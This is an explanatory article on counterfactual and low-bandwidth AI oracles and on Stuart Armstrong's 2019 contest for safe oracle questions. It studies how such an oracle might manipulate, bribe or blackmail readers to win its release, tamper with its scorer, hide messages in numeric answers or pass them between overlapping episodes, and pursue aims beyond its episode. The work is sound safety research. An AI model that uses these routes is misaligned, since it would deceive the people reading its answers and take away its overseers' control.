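# Choosing questions for a counterfactual oracle, and the 2019 oracle question contest

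## How a counterfactual oracle works and what a question must supply

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers people's questions, which makes it look like one of the easier kinds of powerful AI to control. A counterfactual oracle is a proposed version that receives a score only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by using the answer to influence people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out this design and the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, offered $1,000 in a public contest for good questions to put to either kind of oracle.

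Few questions suit a counterfactual oracle, because the true answer has to become available in time to score the oracle. The oracle's answer must also help the people who read it, even though it describes a world in which they did not read it.

### Why accuracy alone is a bad reward

Suppose many investors trust an oracle that forecasts share prices, and its designers reward it for each correct forecast. If it forecasts that a company's shares will collapse, investors may sell, causing the collapse. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true partly because people read it. The oracle gets the same reward whether or not the forecast would have come true without being read. When a self-confirming forecast is easier to get exactly right, the reward favours it.

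Armstrong and O'Rourke also have a graver worry, that a sufficiently capable oracle might use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control. They model this as a single decision in which the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs just end the interaction, but at least one, labelled e, leads to the oracle's release and the highest possible reward. Any competent reward maximiser picks e. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that such an output exists and that the oracle can find it, because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily their answers could sway people. A design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in milder ones.

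Switching the oracle off every time before anybody reads its answer removes its motive to manipulate the reader, but also its motive to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rorke keep the shutdown and occasionally give the oracle a reason to be accurate.

### The design step by step

1. People ask about some quantity F. It can be anything measurable, such as a company's share price three months from now.
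2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which stays out of everyone's sight for the moment.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, written E, takes place. The chance of this, the erasure probability ε, is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of 0. Only afterwards do people read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic scorer waits for the outcome, takes its value f from a source fixed beforehand, and gives the oracle the reward S(f, o), where S is a rule for scoring forecasts.

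The episode is the period from asking the question to scoring it, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. The whole reward fits on one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore gains nothing by using its output e to manipulate people. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and by the time people read an answer, the oracle has already shut down with no reward. This argument assumes that the scorer cannot be manipulated and that the oracle cares only about the current episode.

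### Why the best answer is an honest forecast

In what follows, E with brackets after it stands for an expected value, and the bare letter E for the erasure event. Because the reward is zero without an erasure, the oracle's expected reward for the answer o is

ε · E(S(F, o) | E)

The factor ε is the same whatever the oracle answers, so the best answer maximises the expected score given an erasure. After an erasure nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F. Therefore E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) = m for every o, where m is a fixed number.

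It remains to choose S so that the best report is m. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which the best expected score comes from reporting what one actually expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard recipe for making one. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function g (a curve that bends upwards everywhere) and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

Given an erasure, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the line tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the expected score equals g(m) when o = m and is lower otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by answering m = E(F | E), the value it expects F to take if nobody reads the answer.

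With g(o) = o², the formula becomes 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't affect F², so this is equivalent to the usual squared-error penalty. If a company's profit, given an erasure, is equally likely to be 4 or 10, a forecast of 7 has an expected penalty of 9 and a forecast of 10 has one of 18.

The derivation fails for an ordinary oracle because, if people read o, m becomes a function of o instead of a fixed number. The best answer may then be one that moves m to a convenient value.

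The same construction handles questions with named outcomes. The oracle can name the most likely value of a variable and give its probability, and the scorer applies S to an indicator that is 1 if the named value occurs. An honest probability p then scores g(p) on average. If g is also increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most likely value. For example, if g(p) = p² and the outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming each with its honest probability scores 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average, respectively.

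### A toy experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They invented companies numbered 1 to 26 and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profit of whichever company they named. If an erasure hides the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast.

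For the company whose undisturbed profit is 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6. When people read this forecast, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

More training cannot remove that error. If the undisturbed profit is b, the oracle's forecast settles at b, because it learns only from erased cases, while the profit in the cases that people read is 1.3b. The forecast is therefore off by 0.3b, a squared error of 0.09b². The average of b² over the 26 values of b from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error is about 19, or a typical miss of more than 4 on profits that average 12.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot matches this calculation in shape, since the error on erased forecasts falls to zero with training and the error on published ones does not.

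An oracle scored on the forecasts that people read would instead be trained towards the forecast that proves exactly right after publication. That forecast satisfies o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75b, or 10.5 for the same company. If its designers retrained it after each publication, its forecasts would climb towards 10.5, from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5. The final forecast would be perfectly accurate, but much of its size would come from the effect of publishing it. The counterfactual oracle's forecast is less accurate once people have read it, but it is not inflated by its own publication.

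Whether that exchange is a good one depends on the question. It clearly is for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that make themselves false, since they ask in order to prevent the danger. The case is weaker for a share price, because a reader who wants to know tomorrow's price has to guess how far the forecast will move it. Outside a simulation, the reader isn't given figures like the 70% and the 60%.

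### What a question must specify

The oracle learns whether its answers are right only from the erased cases, so a question must include full instructions for scoring the answer when no one is there to interpret it. After seeing the first entries, Armstrong (2019) added rules to *Contest* that explicitly require two of these instructions, the length of the episode and the way of calculating the outcome. Others follow from the design. The table lists the instructions for two questions. The share-price question is Armstrong's sample of the format, with a source filled in, and the medical question expands an example from the 2017 paper.

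| What the question must fix | Google's share price next month | Whether a medical treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The price of one share | The share of patients who recover in a trial |
| Source | The closing price on a named day | The trial's recorded results |
| Episode length | One month | The length of the trial |
| Scorer | Squared difference between forecast and price | Squared difference between forecast and recovery rate |
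| Commitment after an erasure | Put the question to no oracle for a month | Run the trial, and put the question to no other oracle |

The quantity and its source together supply the ground truth, the outcome the scorer uses to judge an erased answer. Unlike "Will this treatment work?", the question "What fraction of these patients will recover within six months?" specifies a quantity, which a program can read from a file.

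The episode length limits what people can ask about. The oracle must receive its reward by the end of the episode, so a question about a policy's effects over thirty years needs either a thirty-year episode or an estimate of those effects made sooner. If an estimate is used, the oracle forecasts that estimate, including any mistakes in it. A longer episode also leaves more time for something to go wrong with the source.

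The scorer is a potential weak point because it is the only part of the setup that reads the erased answer. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions and to the contest, held that the danger is small if the scorer only measures the distance between the answer and the recorded outcome (Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*). Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical device in the same world as the oracle, and that making it hard to hack is the old problem of confining a hostile system. Dai conceded much of this. Training cannot distinguish a system that reduces the true distance from one that reduces the number the scorer prints, since the two behave alike until one of them finds a way to tamper. Even a system that reduces the true distance might do so by changing the outcome.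 The designers want a system that answers as though it had no influence on the outcome, and Dai thought this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. A simple scorer therefore leaves fewer ways to tamper but does not determine what the trained system aims at.

The commitment is what the users promise to do if an erasure occurs. Some questions hardly need one, since a share price exists whether or not anyone has seen a forecast. But a treatment that nobody tries has no recovery rate, so a question about that rate means nothing unless an erasure leads to a trial. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the scoring works when an answer is erased. The promise also has to be believable, because the oracle forecasts what will actually happen after an erasure. If the users would probably cancel the trial to save money, the forecast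 takes that into account. Nearly every commitment includes a promise not to take an erased question to a second oracle, because people would then read that oracle's answer and the first forecast would no longer describe a world in which nobody had read one.

### How long the wait is and what it costs

ε can be arbitrarily small for an ideal reward maximiser, because it multiplies every expected reward by the same factor. But a system that has to learn from its scored cases learns more slowly when ε is smaller, because fewer cases are scored.

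Suppose ε is 1% and the users ask one question a month, each about something that will be known a month later. An erasure, and with it a scored case, happens on average once every 100 months, or a little over eight years. The chance of having no scored cases in five years is 0.99 to the power 60, about 55%, and the chance of having none in 100 months is about 37%. Ten scored cases would take about 83 years on average.

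When there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately, and the users can start another with a new question without waiting for the month to pass. If they ask a new, unrelated question every day and pause only after an erasure, to wait for the outcome, they will get a scored case about every 130 days.

Asking many questions under a single draw does more. The reward is then the sum of the separate scores:

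R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

With 1,000 questions a month and ε at 1%, the average rises from one scored answer in 100 months to ten a month. Because one draw covers every question, all 1,000 scored answers arrive together after an erasure, and the wait for the first erasure is as long as before. Outcomes from the same month also share the same economy and news, so the oracle learns less from them than from 1,000 outcomes spread over many years. A separate draw for each question would deliver the ten a month steadily, but people would read the forecasts for some companies while those for their competitors were being scored, and the published forecasts could affect the outcomes that the hidden ones predict. A common draw avoids this by hiding all the related forecasts at once.

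If a trial costs $1 million and ε is 1%, the commitment costs only $10,000 per question on average. Users who ask about a hundred treatments can expect to pay for about one trial and get forecasts for the other ninety-nine or so. This makes the oracle worthwhile if its forecasts are good enough to replace trials.

Raising ε to 10% would shorten the average wait from 100 months to ten. It would also raise the average cost to $100,000 a question, and the users would lose one answer in ten. The price of a scored case would stay the same, since each one takes exactly one trial. The users' commitment is believable only if they can pay in full on the day. With ε at 1%, a thousand such questions under one draw cost $10 million on average, but in one month out of a hundred the bill is $1 billion.

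### Zero reward or no training

The formula gives the learning system a reward of 0 after an episode that ends without an erasure. People who discussed the design disagreed about what should happen to the system after such an episode. Some thought a reward of 0 was equivalent to not training on the episode, or at worst slowed learning. Others thought that many meaningless zeros could stop the system from learning anything.

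Both can be right, as an example based on the toy experiment shows. Suppose a learner tries two forecasts, 5 and 20, fifty times each for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, and its score is the negative squared error. With ε at 1%, about one erasure is likely among the hundred attempts. If it falls on a forecast of 5, that attempt scores −1 and the average for 5 is −0.02. The forecast of 20 has never been scored, so its average is 0. A learner that treats the zeros as real scores now prefers 20. In the long run the averages approach −0.01 for 5 and −1.96 for 20, which ranks the forecasts correctly, but only after many more erasures.

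Leaving the unscored episodes out of training avoids this problem, because the learner then has no estimate for 20 until an erasure tests it. Armstrong and O'Rourke did this in their simulation, where the network received feedback only when an erasure occurred. Neither treatment rewards the oracle for influencing its readers, so they are about equally safe, but leaving the episodes out seems clearly better for a system that learns from experience.

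A related worry was that an untrained system tries outputs more or less at random in the early period, people read 99% of them, and one might happen to be a dangerous message. The usual reply was that nothing in the training pushes towards such messages and that the chance of producing one at random is negligible. Training the system beforehand on past data also shortens this period.

What do the erasures add to ordinary machine learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples and then use it? In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano describes two familiar weaknesses of this approach. The world changes after the examples are collected, and the examples contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. He proposes labelling a random sample of the cases that come up in use and continuing to train on them. If the sample is chosen after the system has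 answered, and the system cannot predict the choice, then it cannot tell training cases from ordinary ones, so good behaviour on the training cases carries over to the rest.

Dai pointed out that a counterfactual oracle built with machine learning is this same scheme, where an "erasure" is a case chosen for training. The oracle's answer must also not influence how the label is produced, so the labellers may see the question but not the answer.

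The guarantee covers the oracle's behaviour, but it does not make the forecasts true once people read them, as the example of the company worth 7.8 shows. Dai also did not think the guarantee was enough to call the design safe. The problems he listed as remaining include that the world may change faster than the oracle can adjust, that an imperfect forecast of what a person would do might resemble a person with other values, and that training may produce a system with aims beyond the current episode. A well-chosen question does not remove the last problem, and the reward formula assumes it does not arise.

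### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman proposed a variant that removes both the wait and the commitment. His systems use a learning world and a planning world. The learning world is the real one, where the system acts and builds a record of what happened. The planning world is a model that the system computes from that record to choose its next action. Ordinarily the planning world is as accurate as the system can make it, but Holtman deliberately makes it wrong in one chosen respect.

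His oracle's only action is to display a text on a screen. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever text the oracle picks. A learned function predicts how the world will develop from there, and the oracle grades each candidate answer by how well it matches that prediction. It then displays the best one on the real screen, where people always get to read it, so nobody ever has to run a trial because of an unlucky draw.

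The original design used an observed event as its ground truth. This variant instead uses the learned function's prediction of what would have happened after a blank screen. The answer can be no better than that prediction, which is never checked against an observed outcome because the real screen is never blank. According to Holtman, the particular difficulty of this variant is that the learning system has to make predictions about a situation that does not occur in its records. He reads the real erasures of the 2017 design as a kind of exploration, a deliberate departure from normal behaviour that supplies the missing data.

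The 26 companies show how the gap can mislead a learner. In records made without erasures, every profit follows a published forecast. A learner could work out from these records that publishing a forecast of 0 for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6 would lead to a profit of 4.2. It might then treat a blank screen as much the same as a forecast of 0 and predict 4.2 for that too. The correct figure is 6, but nothing in the records would correct the mistake.

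Holtman suggests a way around this. Most of the time, people were reading an answer to some other question that gave them no information about the current one, so those times can be treated as if the screen had been blank. This should work for questions with little bearing on one another. It is less reliable for two companies in the same trade, because a forecast for one also gives information about the other. It does not help with the untried treatment, because no record contains its recovery rate until somebody runs a trial. Questions like that still require an occasional real erasure, and people who keep their promise when it happens.

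## The 2019 contest: rules, entries and prizes

Armstrong ran the contest in the comments under a post on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He wanted questions that would let people get useful information from an oracle without adding to the risk. The forum dates *Contest* 31 July 2019, but the post was probably public by 8 July, when the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, linked to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, mentioned the prize in its *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) on 6 August.

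Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to put to a counterfactual oracle and $350 for the best question to put to a low-bandwidth one. He kept the other $300 for entries that did not win, and said he would mainly look for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants could submit comments as long as it was still 31 August somewhere in the world.

### The form of an entry

Each entry was a comment in its own thread. It had to start with the word "Submission" and name the oracle design it was for. People could enter as often as they liked, anybody could reply, and entrants could add clarifications if they labelled them as edits. Armstrong suggested that entrants describe the physical set-up, what the oracle would try to predict or maximise, and, for a counterfactual oracle, what its users would do after an erasure.

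He also posted three samples, which he called well formatted but not necessarily good. The first is the question about Google's share price from the table above. In the second, a low-bandwidth oracle picks the company from a list of a thousand that will gain most in percentage terms. The oracle's penalty is the company's actual rank, and the programmers discreetly invest in its choice. In the third, the oracle names the friend who will surprise Armstrong most over the next two weeks, and he decides at the end whether it was right.

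The second sample mistakenly asks the oracle to pick the company that will gain most over the week, but has the programmers rank the companies at the end of the month. An oracle minimizing its penalty would forecast the month, and investors who trusted its choice for the week could lose money. The third has a clear date and penalty (0 or 1), but the verdict is entirely subjective. Armstrong jokingly defended it by saying he has so few friends that the oracle gets only about three bits of influence over him, which is a choice among eight names.

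### The rule Armstrong added

After the first entries, Armstrong added a rule to *Contest* about episode length and how the outcome is calculated. The rule also allows the oracle only one run per episode. An entrant who wanted to use several oracles on the same problem had to justify it.

The limit of one run per episode closes a gap in the safety argument. Suppose users ask an oracle one question on Monday and another on Wednesday, with a separate random draw for each, and the oracle maximizes its total reward for the week. If Monday's answer is not erased, people read it. Wednesday's answer might still be erased and scored, so the oracle has an incentive to write a Monday answer that makes Wednesday's outcome easy to predict. With one run per episode, the oracle has no later reward to prepare for. Armstrong still welcomed schemes in which users ask several questions in a row, as long as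 each one resolves before the next begins.

One entrant posted twelve questions for a low-bandwidth oracle in a single comment, including "What is the most important question which should I ask?" and a question about how to win the contest. Armstrong replied that none would work for a low-bandwidth oracle, which needs a list of possible answers. He said some might work for a counterfactual oracle after changes, but thought they would be highly dangerous if its answers were unrestricted. One of the twelve, whether safe superintelligent AI is possible in theory, did have a list of possible answers, yes and no, but there was no way to find out by a fixed date which was right.

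The question about the most important question can be repaired. The users could promise that, after an erasure, a panel will spend a month choosing the question it considers most important, and a program will compare the panel's choice with the oracle's. The oracle would then be forecasting the panel's choice, which may be worth knowing but is much less than the entrant wanted.

Another entrant listed the possible answers, but his question still did not meet the rule. He asked what would kill him if he was likely to die within ten years while most of humanity lived on, and the options were disease, accident, murder or something else. The ground truth could take ten years or more to arrive, and it would never arrive if he survived. The entry did not explain how to score the oracle in that case. Armstrong referred him to the added rule.

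He gave the same reply to an entry that replaced the score with a promise of a later reward. The oracle writes some advice, and its users switch it off, then either read the advice or store it unread. Once the users are powerful enough to have nothing to fear from the oracle, they reward it if the advice would have been extremely useful. The reward has no set date, and nobody has worked out how to judge advice that nobody followed. The promise also gives the oracle a stake in the distant future, which short episodes are supposed to remove.

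In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, posted six days before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the two oracles work. He wrote that every question must contain some automated way of checking the answer. A counterfactual oracle needs this because nobody may read an erased answer. He did not hold entrants to the rule for low-bandwidth oracles, whose answers people do read. His own sample about surprising friends relied on his personal verdict, and one of the entries he later rewarded depends on human judges.

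He also accepted an idea for recovering lost Bitcoin passwords as a low-bandwidth entry because nobody would ever read the password, even though it does not come from a short list. He said two parts of a five-part entry were too vague about what the oracles receive and when, and the entrant rewrote one of them.

### Who or what does the scoring

The usable entries cover many subjects, from prisons to nuclear treaties, but they differ most in where the score comes from. The table groups them by the source of the score and gives one example of each kind.

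| Source of the score | Example | What the users have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public events and records | Which crimes will the police record next month? | Wait, and keep the records honest |
| A computer program | Find a proof of this theorem | Run a proof checker |
| The result of an action | Which neighbourhoods should people evacuate before a disaster? | Carry out the action and measure what follows |
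| Text that people write later | What will the best posts on a research forum be? | Write the text without seeing the answer |
| Judges who look into the oracle's choice | Which criticism of this plan most deserves attention? | Spend time on the choice and rate it |
| People who consult the oracle on parts of the question | What would a person with such help answer? | Answer the question, passing parts of it to the oracle |

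The first two kinds need little work once the question is set up. The outcome for a proof is available within minutes, so an episode can be very short. The other kinds take people's time or money, and the quality of the score depends on what those people do. A few entries fit two rows. For example, one that asks the oracle to draft a nuclear arms agreement could be scored by the number of countries that sign or by the change in a public forecast of nuclear accidents.

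### Complaints about unstated assumptions

Wei Dai, who posted about ten entries, appears to have been the participant who asked whether entrants had to worry that training might produce a system with a goal other than the one it was scored on, or that a change in circumstances might suddenly make its answers worse. Armstrong told entrants to assume either way, depending on their suggestion.

The questioner then asked how capable the oracle was supposed to be. Armstrong's examples seemed to need an oracle more intelligent than any person, and the value of a question depends on how such an oracle came about. If a single project is far ahead, the rest of the world looks much as it does today. If progress was more even, many other AIs are almost as capable as the oracle and may be writing some of the text or moving some of the prices it has to forecast. The questioner was also concerned that,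 with only one main prize for each design, an entry that assumed something Armstrong found very unlikely would probably lose without its author knowing why.

Armstrong replied that the ideal entry would have a huge benefit and complete safety under minimal assumptions, but that in practice entrants would have to trade assumptions against impact. He did not say which to favor. A very effective scheme with few assumptions might win, and so might a fantastically effective one with stronger assumptions. This allowed a wider range of entries but made them harder to compare. Forecasting next month's crimes requires the oracle to be good at statistics, while forecasting a research forum's best future posts requires it to do something close to research. Armstrong did not specify how to weigh that difference, either in the rules or in his later explanation of the awards.

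Paul Christiano raised a more fundamental objection in a discussion under evhub's entry. He considered it speculative to argue that an oracle is safe because manipulation earns no reward, since this assumes that the trained system is trying to get the reward. He wanted an argument that some of the models training could produce have the desired property, and that training will find one of them.

Dai took this as an argument against the whole contest's set-up, which seemed to invite reasoning from incentives and to reward entries that did well under it. Christiano partly agreed. He answered that his objection applied to reasoning from incentives in general, but more strongly where the incentives differ from what a plausible training process would select. He also wanted entrants to specify the training method. His default was the usual practice of picking the model that has predicted best so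 far, counting only the erased cases.

In the same discussion, evhub made a related point about their own entry, arguing that anyone who trains a system to behave as a counterfactual oracle should expect it to care about more than the erased cases. In evhub's view, the contest therefore makes sense only for people who already assume this problem can be solved. Armstrong's rules allowed that assumption, and entrants could win without showing how to build the oracle.

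In a comment on the reminder, Dai also suggested that future contests reserve some of the prize money for good criticism. He argued that entrants already had a motive to find faults in rival entries but non-entrants did not, and that it seemed unfair for someone to make an important contribution through a critique alone and get nothing. Armstrong thanked him and called it a good idea.

### The awards

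Armstrong (2020) announced the awards in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* on 17 June 2020, nine and a half months after the deadline, and apologized for the delay.

| Recipient | Sum | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $350 | The best questions for a counterfactual oracle, which forecast what people would achieve if they did some difficult work themselves |
| Wei Dai and William_S | $350 jointly | The best low-bandwidth questions: finding evidence of crime (Dai) and criticising plans (William_S) |
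| cousin_it | $150 | Finding a flaw in oracles whose forecast periods overlap, which lets messages pass back from one to the next |
| evhub | $50 | Using oracles for iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person helped by earlier copies of it |
| Paul Christiano | $50 | A useful critique of evhub's entry |
| Gurkenglas | $25 | Using an oracle to see how predictable history was |
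| romeostevensit | $25 | A very thorough outline of the issues around oracles |

If Dai and William_S split their prize evenly, Dai received $525, more than half the total. He had earlier asked whether his idea about forum posts would be penalized for not being very novel, and Armstrong replied only by encouraging him to enter other ideas as well. In the end, usefulness counted for more than novelty, at least for the main prize. Two-thirds of the $300 reserve rewarded people for finding faults, with $150 for a flaw that affects many of the entries, including several of Dai's, and $50 for a critique by someone who took part by commenting on another person's entry.

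### How predictable was history?

Gurkenglas wanted a low-bandwidth oracle to draw a graph of how well the Solomonoff prior, an ideal predictor, would have predicted recorded history. The Solomonoff prior is a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have generated a sequence of data. It gives shorter programs more weight and discards each program once the data contradict it.

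If the predictor reads historical records in order and gives probability p to the record that actually comes next, its score changes by log₂ p, which is zero when p is 1 and negative otherwise. A record given a probability of 1/2 lowers the score by 1 point, and one given 0.9 lowers it by about 0.15. The total falls steeply while the predictor gives low probabilities to the records that come next, and more slowly as it learns.

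Gurkenglas proposed interpreting the shape of this curve. If it soon straightens, the predictor has apparently found the laws of the universe and is simulating history from them, with only a steady amount of chance remaining. If it keeps bending for long, the predictor is relying on rough models and needs more data to sort good ones from bad. A flatter stretch during the Cold War would mean the predictor had learned to expect no nuclear war, because records continue only where people survive to write them.

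The Cold War effect would be hard to see. If an ordinary predictor put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year, it would lose 40 × log₂(1/0.98), or about 1.2 points, over forty years without one. A predictor that had learned the lesson about survival would avoid that loss, but a predictor could lose thousands of points on a single page of newspaper text. The oracle's graph would also have no ground truth, because nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly. Nor is a graph a choice from a short list. Armstrong admitted he had no idea how to make the scheme work precisely, but he found it fascinating.

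### An outline of questions in general

The contribution from romeostevensit was notes on questions in general, with no particular question for either oracle. In them, romeostevensit treats a question as a form with a blank and most questions as underspecified, so the answerer has to infer from shared context which answers are allowed. On this view, each type of question is a type of search. "Who", "where" and "when" narrow down candidates the asker already has in mind, while a request for an explanation is a search for a more compact account of causes than the asker had, though that account may still be too coarse to predict much.

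The notes suggest two uses for a very powerful answerer. It could find the best points in a space far too large for people to search, such as the experiments that would most easily overturn a major scientific claim. It could also describe a space that people do not know how to define, such as human values. Only the first use fits the contest well, since people can run an experiment and record what happens, but nobody has a way to score a description of human values. The notes touch on this difference when they observe that candidates are easy to generate and hard to check for some problems, and the reverse for others.

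They also say a question may be malformed because the right answer lies outside the set the asker had in mind. An asker could check by asking whether the question makes sense and which other framings might get an interesting answer. A low-bandwidth oracle can't help with that unless its list of answers includes an option such as "none of these".

The last part of the notes concerns the security question of whether an answerer could lead a person, one step at a time, into carrying out a harmful procedure that no single answer reveals. As a test, romeostevensit proposed taking one person through the whole process, then a second person through the same steps in a scrambled order, to see whether the answers diverge.

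## Questions that events or a computer program can score

Many of the entries need no human judge. A public event may settle the answer within weeks, the outcome may already be recorded where the oracle cannot see it, or a program may check the answer within minutes. Users have fewer promises to keep when the score arrives sooner.

### Prices, tournaments and yes-or-no questions

Armstrong's sample question about Google's share price needs only a closing price and a squared-error score. In *Contest* he claimed that the answer would show the company's true value and could eventually remove noise from the stock market. The first claim goes too far, because the oracle forecasts what traders will pay in a month if nobody reads the forecast, and those traders may be wrong. The second is more plausible. If the price is $100 today and everybody reads a forecast of $110, buyers will push the price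 towards $110 at once instead of over a month. Somebody who only wants to make money would do better to keep the forecast private, since it loses its value once other traders have acted on it.

An oracle scored by squared error does best by giving the average outcome, which can mislead. If a court ruling will send the price to $80 or $140 with equal chances, the best answer is $110, a price that almost certainly won't occur. Another entrant, who wanted forecasts of commodity prices, share prices and sports bets, suggested asking for a probability for each plausible price. A proper scoring rule can evaluate these probabilities too, and they would show the reader both possibilities.

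Writing the questions is much of the work, and one entrant proposed taking them from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. According to its *FAQ*, the site specifies its questions carefully so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count. The users give the oracle all the questions that will resolve before some date T, and it returns a list of question numbers with a forecast for each. After an erasure, the scorer waits until T and counts the points the oracle would have earned if it had posted its forecasts on the day it was asked. Users get forecasts on every subject the site covers, and nobody has to write a new scoring procedure.

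The oracle will maximise its points, so the users need to know how the site awards them. An honest probability is still the best answer if the points compare one forecaster's proper score with the crowd's. In a tournament where only first place counts, a contestant does better with extreme forecasts, which usually fail but occasionally beat everyone.

Another entrant had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events. This entrant proposed a list of yes-or-no questions scored by the Brier rule, such as whether a foreign leader would still be in office at the end of the year and whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability given to "yes" and x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. If the oracle gives 90% to an event that happens, and 20% and 60% to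 two that do not, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the Brier score is about 0.137. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

This is squared error applied to yes-or-no outcomes, so an honest probability does best.

This entry has a flaw in its last step. After an erasure, people would settle the questions, uncover the oracle's percentages and calculate the score. They would then be reading an erased answer before the oracle receives its reward, which the design is supposed to prevent. Even a hundred percentages, each a whole number from 0 to 100, can carry about 665 bits, enough for some 80 characters of text. The flaw is easy to fix by having a program calculate the score, so that nobody has to see the percentages.

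The same entrant described a problem that is harder to fix. During the project, two countries signed a peace treaty that broke down two days later. Most forecasters got the question wrong because they did not expect a lasting peace and so gave the treaty a low probability. A forecaster aiming only for a good score should have predicted a very temporary treaty, but that forecast would have been little use to the people who asked. Vague wording causes a different problem, because if the question is whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's opinion, the oracle forecasts that opinion rather than the country's safety.

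Users can reduce the first problem by asking more than one question. If an oracle gives a 60% chance that a treaty will be signed this year and a 10% chance that it will still be in force a year after signing, readers can see the risk of a two-day treaty. However, asking both questions means the episode can last up to two years.

### Outcomes too far away to wait for

A question about a distant event needs something other than the outcome to score it by. The entrant who wanted the oracle to draft a nuclear arms agreement suggested using the change in the median forecast on Metaculus, for example on a 2019 question about whether a major nuclear or radiological accident would happen before 2022. The scorer could read the median within weeks instead of waiting for 2022.

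If the forecasters' median replaced the actual outcome in scoring, the oracle's reward would depend on what changes forecasters' minds. An agreement that sounds reassuring could score as well as one that makes accidents less likely. Scoring by the median is safer when the oracle only predicts what the median will be on a given day, but then the oracle would get no reward for being more accurate than the forecasters.

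Another substitute is to check forecasts against one another. Suppose an oracle gives 30% to a treaty by 2030 and 25% to the same treaty by 2040. At least one figure must be wrong, because a treaty signed by 2030 has also been signed by 2040. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and the chance of two events together must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. An oracle that gives 50% to A, 40% to B given A, and 30% to both happening is inconsistent, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A program can find such contradictions on the day of the forecast.

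But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. An oracle could make up a set of probabilities that passes every consistency check without any knowledge of treaties. If it were rewarded only for consistency, it would have no incentive to learn about them.

Combining the consistency checks with real outcomes helps a little. A scorer can test whether 5% is a good forecast for a treaty this month, and a consistent oracle must then give at least 5% for a treaty by 2040. This rules out very few answers about 2040. An oracle's record on short-term questions may be a good reason to trust its longer forecasts, but users have to make that inference themselves, and no score directly supports it.

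### Events that destroy the scorer

Wei Dai's entry "Pre-crime" asks a counterfactual oracle to forecast future crimes so that people can prevent them. The scorer mechanically compares the forecasts with a database of crimes that occurred. Dai noticed that the oracle would never forecast a crime that disables the oracle or its scorer. This gap matters most for the worst crimes, such as his examples of the unauthorised launch of a powerful AI and an unauthorised physics experiment that endangers everyone. He gave the same warning about an oracle that forecasts future newspaper articles, which would miss any disaster bad enough to disable it and might give its readers a false sense of security.

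An oracle that gets no reward if its scorer is destroyed will forecast the future on the assumption that the scorer survives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody will attack and destroy the scorer this week, and the oracle's reward is 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. If there is no attack, a forecast of 30% gets a reward of 0.91 and a forecast of 0% gets a reward of 1. If there is an attack, both get nothing. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting 0%.

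Another participant proposed giving the oracle a default reward immediately, equal to what its forecast would earn if the attack happened. If the scorer still exists at the end of the week, it adds the reward for no attack minus the reward for an attack. With a forecast of 30%, the oracle gets 0.51 at once and another 0.40 if there is no attack. The total is the correct score in both cases, even though nobody would be left to give a reward after an attack.

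| Forecast of an attack | Expected reward, paid only if the scorer survives | Expected reward with the default | Average reward in the weeks that the scorer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The middle columns show that the repair works for an ideal reward maximiser, because 30% becomes the better forecast. The last column shows why Dai did not think it would work for an oracle built with machine learning, though he granted that it might if people could directly program the oracle to care about its reward. A trained oracle is shaped only by the episodes that its training process survives. No attack destroyed the system in those episodes, so a forecast of 0% has always done better than one of 30%. A successful attack destroys the system before it can learn from the reward given just beforehand.

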